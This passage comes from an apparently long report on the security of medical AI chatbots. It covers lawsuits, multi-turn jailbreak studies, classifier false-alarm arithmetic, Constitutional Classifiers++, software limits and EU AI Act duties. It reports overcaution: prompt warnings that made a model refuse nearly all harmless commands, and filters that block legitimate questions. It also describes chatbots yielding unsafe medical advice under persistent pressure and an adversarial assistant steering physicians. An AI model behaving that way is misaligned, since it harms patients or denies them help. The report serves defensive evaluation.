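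OpenAI said in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that it expected more cases, and more have followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed their own suits on 14 October 2026. Florida had sued in June. The eight attorneys general accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe, and list dangerous medical advice and failure to discourage suicide among the harms. They also point out that some guardrails are easy to circumvent. This counts against the company in their suits, whereas OpenAI cites the act of circumvention in its own defence in the Raine case.

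Four more private suits followed the same day, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expect them to join the combined proceeding. By mid-October the Raine case apparently still had no trial date and no ruling on the circumvention defence.

### Has an attack on a medical product injured a patient?

Mindgard's reports, Utah's public update on its pilot and the accounts of the suits against OpenAI describe no patient injury from a deliberate attack on a medical AI product. Raine used a general chatbot, not a medical product. Mindgard used invented patients, and the physicians in Barrit and colleagues' study made their harmful decisions on anonymised cases.

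The lack of a documented injury is some evidence, though fairly weak, that such injuries are not common. Journalists, lawyers and regulators are looking for harm from AI, and a clear case would attract a lot of attention. But these products are new, and a wrong dose from a falsified note would look like an ordinary mistake by a doctor or a machine. A clinician who had jailbroken the hospital's tool would have a strong reason not to mention it. Most of the physicians whom the adversarial assistant misled noticed nothing they could have reported.

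### Does ordinary error do more harm than attack?

Critics of red-teaming can object that deliberate attacks are a distraction, because medical AI harms more people through unprovoked errors. Two recent suits against OpenAI fit this view. In one, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). In the other, a Florida pastor alleges that inaccurate advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in the lungs (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). Neither allegation, as Law360 summarises it, depends on a jailbreak.

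Wu and colleagues give the most careful estimate of such errors. They built a benchmark called NOHARM from 100 cases that primary care doctors had sent to specialists for advice. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for how much good or harm each would do. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians who rated that action agreed.

Following the recommendations of 20 language models and four clinical AI tools could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools, which search medical sources before answering, had the lowest rates. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for even the worst system.

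These rates measure potential harm, assuming someone follows the advice as if it were complete. The cases were also puzzling enough for a doctor to consult a specialist, so the rates may not apply to everyday questions. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing if the model had only implied it.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. This strengthens the objection, because later checks are poorly suited to catching omissions. A pharmacist can question a dose that is three times too high but wouldn't be told about a test that nobody ordered. In controlled experiments, attackers mostly tried to add something wrong, such as a dangerous drug, which the next person could notice.

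BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports a February 2025 test of five chatbots popular with the general public. The researchers asked 250 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They rated 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic. A problematic answer was one that could plausibly lead a reader to an ineffective treatment or to harm if followed without professional guidance. The chatbots refused only two questions.

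That 50% comes from questions the researchers worded to push the chatbots towards misinformation, so it is not the rate of unprovoked error. They acknowledge that this wording may have overstated the problem. The test falls somewhere between ordinary use and a very mild attack, but the result still applies to some real conversations because many patients ask leading questions without meaning any harm.

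ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* announces the 2026 ranking from an American patient safety organisation. "Misuse" here means relying on chatbots for medical decisions when nobody has validated them for that purpose, so the top ranking is not evidence about jailbreaks. In one of ECRI's tests, a chatbot wrongly approved placing a surgical electrode where it could have burned the patient. The entry closest to a deliberate attack, cybersecurity risks from old medical devices, ranks eighth.

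ECRI bases its ranking on incident investigations, reporting databases and its own tests, but the announcement includes no injury count and no discussion of attacks on chatbots. ECRI tested only general chatbots, not products designed for health, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026*. The ranking therefore supports concern about ordinary error in general chatbots but provides little evidence about products such as Doctronic and Heidi.

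A rough calculation with Barrit and colleagues' figures also supports the objection. With the aligned assistant, 2% of decisions were harmful, and the adversarial one added 47 percentage points. Attackers would therefore have to make the assistant adversarial in about 4% of consultations to add as many harmful decisions as ordinary use already produces. The true threshold is probably higher, because most real assistants are less reliable than one that knows the correct options in advance. Nothing suggests that attackers manipulate anywhere near 4% of consultations.

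Ordinary error therefore probably does more harm today than attacks do, because many more people use these systems honestly. Deployers still have reason to guard against attacks. A manipulated assistant was far more dangerous per decision than one that had not been manipulated, and an attacker can aim the harm at a particular patient. The number of attacks can also rise suddenly if someone publishes a working method, while error rates usually change only when a company changes its product or people start using it differently.

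The objection also depends on errors and attacks being easy to separate. A patient who insists on a mistaken belief until the chatbot agrees has used the same pressure as an attacker, without intending an attack. A guardrail that fails too easily under this pressure therefore also causes ordinary errors.

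## What makes these systems harder to break, and at what cost?

Warnings in the prompt and filters around the model make jailbreaks harder, while limits in ordinary software reduce the damage from those that succeed. Most of these defences have drawbacks for honest users, such as refused questions, vaguer answers or extra checking.

### Warnings in the prompt

The easiest defence to add is a sentence telling the model to be careful. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested leading models on fictional patient cases that each contained one invented disease, symptom or test, with and without a one-line reminder that the information might be inaccurate. On average, the models treated the invented detail as real in 66% of cases without the reminder and 44% with it. For GPT-4o, the rate fell from 53% to 23%.

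In Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation*, a senior researcher says the reminder cut errors "nearly in half", but the average reduction was closer to a third. That is still a good result for one added sentence, particularly against honest mistakes such as a misremembered test name.

The study did not test determined attackers, as nobody argued with a model after it had spotted the false detail. A warning is in the same stream of text as the user's message, so a persistent user may be able to override it, as happened with Heidi's written ban on diagnosis. A warning probably adds very little to the effort of a deliberate jailbreak.

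Warnings cost almost nothing to run, but they can make a model too cautious. In the robot test by Nakao and Takemoto, reminders to behave responsibly made one small medical model refuse nearly all harmless commands. A deployer who adds a warning should therefore test the model on ordinary questions as well as dangerous ones.

### Classifiers that screen the conversation

Many input and output filters are classifiers, separate models that sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless. A classifier is not trained to please users, so persuasion that works on the chatbot may fail on it.

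Sheoran and Hao (2026), in *MultiTurnPSB*, tested one on patient-facing medical conversations. They took Corbeil and colleagues' 466 patient questions, which cover harmful advice, misdiagnosis, unlicensed practice, misinformation and discrimination. They extended each question into a conversation of four user messages, in which the user kept pressing for an unsafe answer. In the strongest attack, another language model wrote each new message after reading the chatbot's last reply. A grading model used Corbeil and colleagues' five-point scale and counted scores of 3 or more as unsafe.

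| Unsafe answers after each user message | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, follow-ups written in advance | 34.5% | 50.9% | 60.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, attacker that adapts | 34.8% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini with a classifier, attacker that adapts | 17.2% | 46.1% | 29.0% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, attacker that adapts | 31.8% | 28.3% | 10.5% | 4.1% |

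Nearly all of the increase in unsafe answers from the unprotected GPT-4.1-mini came with the attacker's second message. About half of these second messages used no sophisticated strategy and only restated the request, so the attack depends more on persistence than skill. The share of unsafe answers rose most for health misinformation, from 15.0% to 83.8%. The models had no system prompt, so a finished product might resist the attack better.

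The classifier reduced unsafe answers by 52 percentage points by the fourth message. When it detected a risk, it added a label to the user's message with the name of the risk and instructions for the chatbot's response, but it did not block anything. By the fourth message, it chose the right category less than half the time, but most of its errors confused one risk with another, and it missed only 1.5% of hostile messages altogether.

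Almost every hostile message would therefore have carried a label, yet more than a quarter of the answers were unsafe. Most of these failures probably occurred because the chatbot did not follow the label. A classifier that blocked messages instead of labeling them would have prevented more failures, but its false alarms would have done more harm.

The classifier adds modest effort for an attacker. If every four-message conversation had the same chance of ending in an unsafe answer, an attacker would need 1.3 conversations on average without the classifier and 3.8 with it. The extra conversations would take minutes, although some questions may never produce an unsafe answer.

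Choosing a different base model had a larger effect than adding the classifier. Claude Sonnet 4.5 initially gave unsafe answers at almost the same rate as GPT-4.1-mini but became safer as the pressure continued. However, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote the attacks, its rate of unsafe answers rose to 49.4% at the second message. The later results from that test are unreliable because the attacking model increasingly refused to write attacks, and the software passed its refusals to the chatbot as if a user had typed them.

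The classifier flagged 45% of the 100 harmless prompts that Sheoran and Hao used to measure false alarms. A classifier based on Claude Sonnet flagged 16% and also missed fewer harmful prompts. The harmless prompts came from a test of excessive caution, not from patients, and they resemble unsafe requests on the surface. Sheoran and Hao nevertheless treat these rates as the share of safe patient questions that a deployed system would flag. The classifiers would probably flag a smaller share of ordinary questions about a cold, though they might well flag a parent's question about how many tablets are dangerous.

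### How false alarms add up

Suppose a health service has 100,000 conversations, of which 100 are hostile. A classifier with a 45% false-alarm rate flags about 45,000 of the harmless ones. Even if it catches every hostile conversation, only about one in 450 flags is a real attack. A reviewer who spent one minute on each flag would need about 750 hours to find the 100 attacks.

In general, if *h* is the share of conversations that are hostile, *c* the share of those that the classifier catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, then

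hostile share of flags = *hc* / (*hc* + (1 − *h*)*f*)

When attacks are rare, the share of flags that are real is close to *hc*/*f*. Halving the false-alarm rate therefore roughly doubles that share, but raising the catch rate from 95% to 100% hardly changes it.

Other classifiers have much lower false-alarm rates. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested four on 1,100 dangerous medical queries and 1,000 harmless medical exam questions. The table applies the rates for three of these, and for the two classifiers from the multi-turn study, to the same imaginary health service. The catch rates for Li and colleagues' classifiers are calculated from their counts, which in one case gives a slightly different figure from their published percentage.

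| Classifier | Dangerous requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | False alarms | Hostile share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini (Sheoran and Hao) | 94.6% | 45% | 44,955 | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet (Sheoran and Hao) | 99.1% | 16% | 15,984 | 0.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Li and colleagues) | 98.6% | 7.4% | 7,393 | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (Li and colleagues) | 96.6% | 3.8% | 3,796 | 2.5% |
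| OpenAI's moderation filter (Li and colleagues) | 46.0% | 0.2% | 200 | 19% |

The two studies used very different harmless text. Exam questions are less likely to look alarming than prompts chosen to look that way, so the false-alarm rate for patients may lie between the two studies' results. The catch rates may also overstate how well the filters stop determined attackers, who can change their wording after a block. None of the five filters combined a high catch rate with a very low false-alarm rate. OpenAI's filter produced few false alarms but missed more than half of the dangerous queries.

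Blocking can also leave people at risk without help. Li and colleagues scored how often a model gave safe and useful guidance, such as directing the person to a clinician, in reply to a dangerous query. Llama 3.1 scored 96.2 out of 100 alone but 1.3 with Llama Guard in front of it, because the filter replaced good refusals with blocks that offered no guidance. Unsafe answers fell only from 1.6% to 0.1%. For a user in crisis, losing that guidance would outweigh the small drop in unsafe answers. A deployer can reduce this harm by showing emergency contacts and a way to reach a person when the filter blocks a request.

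### Stronger classifiers

The best published results come from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that would refuse 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. The researchers measured the new rate by running the classifiers on real traffic without letting them block anything.

The earlier version screened questions and answers separately, so attackers could disguise an answer so that it made sense only alongside the question. The new system judges each answer in the context of its question. To save computing power, a detector that uses the model's internal activity screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more computationally demanding classifier. The combination used about one-fortieth as much computing power as the researchers' first classifier that read questions and answers together.

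It also increased the effort an attack takes far more than the medical classifier did. Red-teamers found four universal jailbreaks for the earlier system, which took 27 hours each on average. For the first version that read questions and answers together, they found one, which took 100 hours. They found none for the final system in more than 1,700 hours, though one may still exist. Paid red-teamers had also found none for an intermediate version, but more expert testers later succeeded with automated tools and a lot of work.

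These classifiers cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few ordinary users ask about. A medical classifier built the same way would probably block more legitimate questions or miss more dangerous ones.

A small health company also cannot easily copy the whole design, because the low-compute detector needs access to the base model's internal activity, which makers of commercial models normally do not share. The company can still add its own filters for questions and answers.

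### Limits outside the model

Ordinary software can restrict what a jailbroken model is able to do. The jailbreak may be as easy as before, but fewer successes lead to harm, and the worst result is less serious. These limits reduce the last two terms of the expected-harm formula, so they still work when the attacker has found a method that nobody anticipated.

The simplest example of a safeguard is a list of permitted drugs, such as the one Doctronic describes for Utah. The software that enforces the list should also count renewals, since a patient could otherwise collect several supplies of a permitted drug. The drawback is that patients whose medicine is not on the list have to see a doctor.

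A dose check compares the proposed dose with a limit for that patient, which might depend on age, weight, kidney function and previous prescriptions. A limit on starting doses for people who have never taken opioids could have stopped the tripled OxyContin dose from passing as standard. The check has to take its data from a source that the attacker cannot edit. If a patient can change their recorded prescriptions by talking to the chatbot, the check will approve a dose based on a false history. Some patients need unusually high doses, such as those in palliative care who have taken opioids for months, and the check would delay their treatment until a clinician confirmed the dose.

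Deployers can also keep unverified text out of the medical record. The software can store what a patient says in a chat separately, label where it came from, and add it to the patient's history only after a clinician confirms it. A false dose would then affect only that conversation, not later ones as well. Confirmation takes up some of the time that note-writing tools are supposed to save. A practice could limit the work by requiring confirmation only for medicines, doses, allergies and diagnoses.

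Narrow permissions matter most for tools that can act. Goh and colleagues point out that the more a model can read and change, the more severe an attack can be. Their example is a discharge assistant that may draft instructions and prepare changes to a patient's medicines, but needs a clinician's approval before it updates the medication list or sends a referral. Narrow permissions also limit indirect prompt injection. If an imported letter contains a hidden instruction to email patient records to a stranger, a tool that cannot send email cannot carry it out.

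Approval by a clinician is less dependable than the other limits, because most of the physicians in Barrit and colleagues' experiment did not notice an assistant steering them. A reviewer would be more likely to catch a false dose if the software showed it beside the patient's last confirmed dose, taken directly from the pharmacy's records.

These measures do little to protect a distressed user who only wants to read an answer. That protection depends on the model, the classifiers and whether the service can connect the user with someone who can help.

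### Measures that continue after launch

Requiring a login and limiting repeated attempts can add a lot of effort for an attacker at low cost. In the earlier example of a chatbot that gives a forbidden answer on 5% of tries, an attacker needed 10 minutes on average. If the service allowed only five refused requests a day, the average would rise to about four days, although the attacker would still have a 23% chance of success on the first day. Someone with several accounts could try more often, so the limit works best where each account belongs to an identified patient or employee.

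Account bans are harder to justify in healthcare, because a banned user may be a patient in crisis and could lose access to appointments as well as the chatbot. False alarms add to the problem. If a service banned anyone with three flagged conversations out of ten, it would ban about 90% of its honest users at a 45% false-alarm rate, and about one in a million at a 0.2% rate. In practice, false alarms would be concentrated among certain patients, because someone with an alarming but legitimate concern will keep asking about it. A health service could instead pause the chatbot after repeated flags and offer a conversation with a member of staff.

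Goh and colleagues recommend logging all blocked requests and actions, with alerts for suspicious patterns. Logs help a hospital find out which notes an attack affected, but they also contain sensitive conversations, so the hospital has to restrict who can read them.

Companies also need to hear about faults that their own staff miss. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe inconsistent reporting routes across the leading AI companies and non-disclosure agreements that stop researchers from publishing. Testing for harmful output usually breaks a company's terms of use, and the legal protection companies offer security researchers often excludes jailbreaks. A medical company can solve much of this by publishing a contact address, giving written permission for careful testing, and letting the person who found the fault check the fix, as Heidi eventually did. This takes staff time but doesn't remove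 anything patients use.

Every change of model requires new tests. In Li and colleagues' test, Llama 3.1 gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of dangerous medical queries, while UltraMedical, a version with further medical training, did so for 61.2%. Another medical version did so for only 4.8%. UltraMedical models had done well in Nakao and Takemoto's robot test, so a good result on one test may be a poor guide to results on another.

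An upgrade from the original maker can also make a model less safe. GPT-5.5 gave unsafe answers to 4.1% of the queries, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.3. In their expert-guided test, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but they found Grok 4.5 at least as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 in the other four areas. Girish Nadkarni, who heads AI at Mount Sinai, also argues in ConsultantLive that models need regular reassessment because companies keep retraining and updating them.

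### FAR.AI's minimum standard

FAR.AI's proposed Minimal Standard for Safeguards gives buyers a common test for the base model. It requires defences that stop any known or easily discovered attack built from FAR.AI's 67 techniques from reliably producing usable help with weapons or cyberattacks. Other leading companies have already put everything it requires into use. Timm and colleagues recommend several independent layers of defence, including monitors for the model's reasoning and filters that check the whole conversation.

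A model that passes the standard may still be insecure, because the standard, like the leaderboard, omits adaptive attacks and health advice. Failing is more informative, because it means that someone can break the model with methods that competing models already resist. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could make the standard a condition of public purchasing. A public hospital could use it to rule out weakly defended base models before starting the more expensive medical tests.

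### What should a hospital ask a vendor to show?

Goh and colleagues divide responsibility for securing a medical language model among four groups. Developers document the base model and every change to it, screen inputs, and filter outputs. The hospital's IT security team verifies those documents, checks the model for hidden tampering, controls logins, and keeps the logs. A clinical governance committee defines what the tool may be used for and tests how it handles unsafe medical requests. Clinicians approve high-impact actions. The IT team and the committee repeat the jailbreak tests as new attacks appear.

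The framework is useful for questioning a vendor, particularly if the hospital asks for evidence instead of assurances, but it sets no pass marks.

| Subject | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Base model | Its name and version, any further training, and a promise of notice before it changes |
| Jailbreak tests | Results for the finished product on medical requests, over several messages, with the number of attempts and the grading method |
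| False alarms | The share of ordinary patient and staff questions that the product refuses or flags |
| Permissions | A list of the data it can read and the actions it can take, with the limits that ordinary software enforces |
| Records | What the product saves, how it labels unconfirmed statements, and who confirms them |
| Monitoring | A sample log of blocked requests and actions, and the name of the team that reviews it |
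| Fault reports | A contact address, past response times, and proof that an outside tester has checked a repair |

Evaluators should report jailbreak results separately for each type of request, because an average can hide a serious weakness. Grok 4.3 gave unsafe answers to only 8.7% of Li and colleagues' queries overall, but to 75.5% of those that presented chemical or biological weapons as a medical subject.

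A vendor could also report its result on a shared test. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) draws on published attacks from eight categories and keeps secret exactly which ones it uses, which makes it harder for a company to prepare its product for the test. The benchmark is general, so a good result would not replace tests on medical requests.

Hospitals can do some testing themselves. Goh and colleagues advise using cases that resemble the department's own patients. Mount Sinai's researchers suggest their invented-term method as a check before clinical use. A nurse could put a made-up test name into a fictional case and see whether the tool flags it, which takes a few minutes and no technical skill. A tool that passes shows some resistance to false information, but the hospital still needs a red team to find out how the tool responds to someone who keeps trying to break it.

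### What European law will require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must withstand unauthorised third parties' attempts to exploit weaknesses to change their use, output or performance. Where appropriate, makers must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks such as data poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article does not set a maximum attack success rate or a minimum number of hours that a system must withstand attack.

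It clearly covers an outsider who hides instructions in a medical letter. A patient who jailbreaks a chatbot through their own account is a harder case, because they are an authorised user. The duty to deal with manipulated inputs may still apply, but a company could dispute that. The people most at risk from an easily broken health chatbot are often its own users.

The duty applies to two groups of medical systems. The first is AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and that an outside body must assess before sale. This includes most software that helps clinicians decide on a diagnosis or treatment. The second is AI for stand-alone uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as emergency triage and deciding who is eligible for public healthcare. Neither group would normally include a note-writing tool that only records and summarises, or a general chatbot that its maker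 does not offer for medical purposes.

None of these duties apply yet, because amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the new dates cover the part of the Act that contains Article 15. The duties will apply to the listed stand-alone uses from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. They will apply to AI in regulated products, which the law firm Cooley says include medical devices, from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

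Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that a listed stand-alone system on the market before its date must comply only if its maker substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those used by some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The European Commission can also limit duties under the Act where a sector's own law already has equivalent rules on AI, so the requirements for medical devices could still change. Until these dates, a European hospital that wants evidence that a system resists jailbreaks will mostly have to get it through its contract with the vendor.
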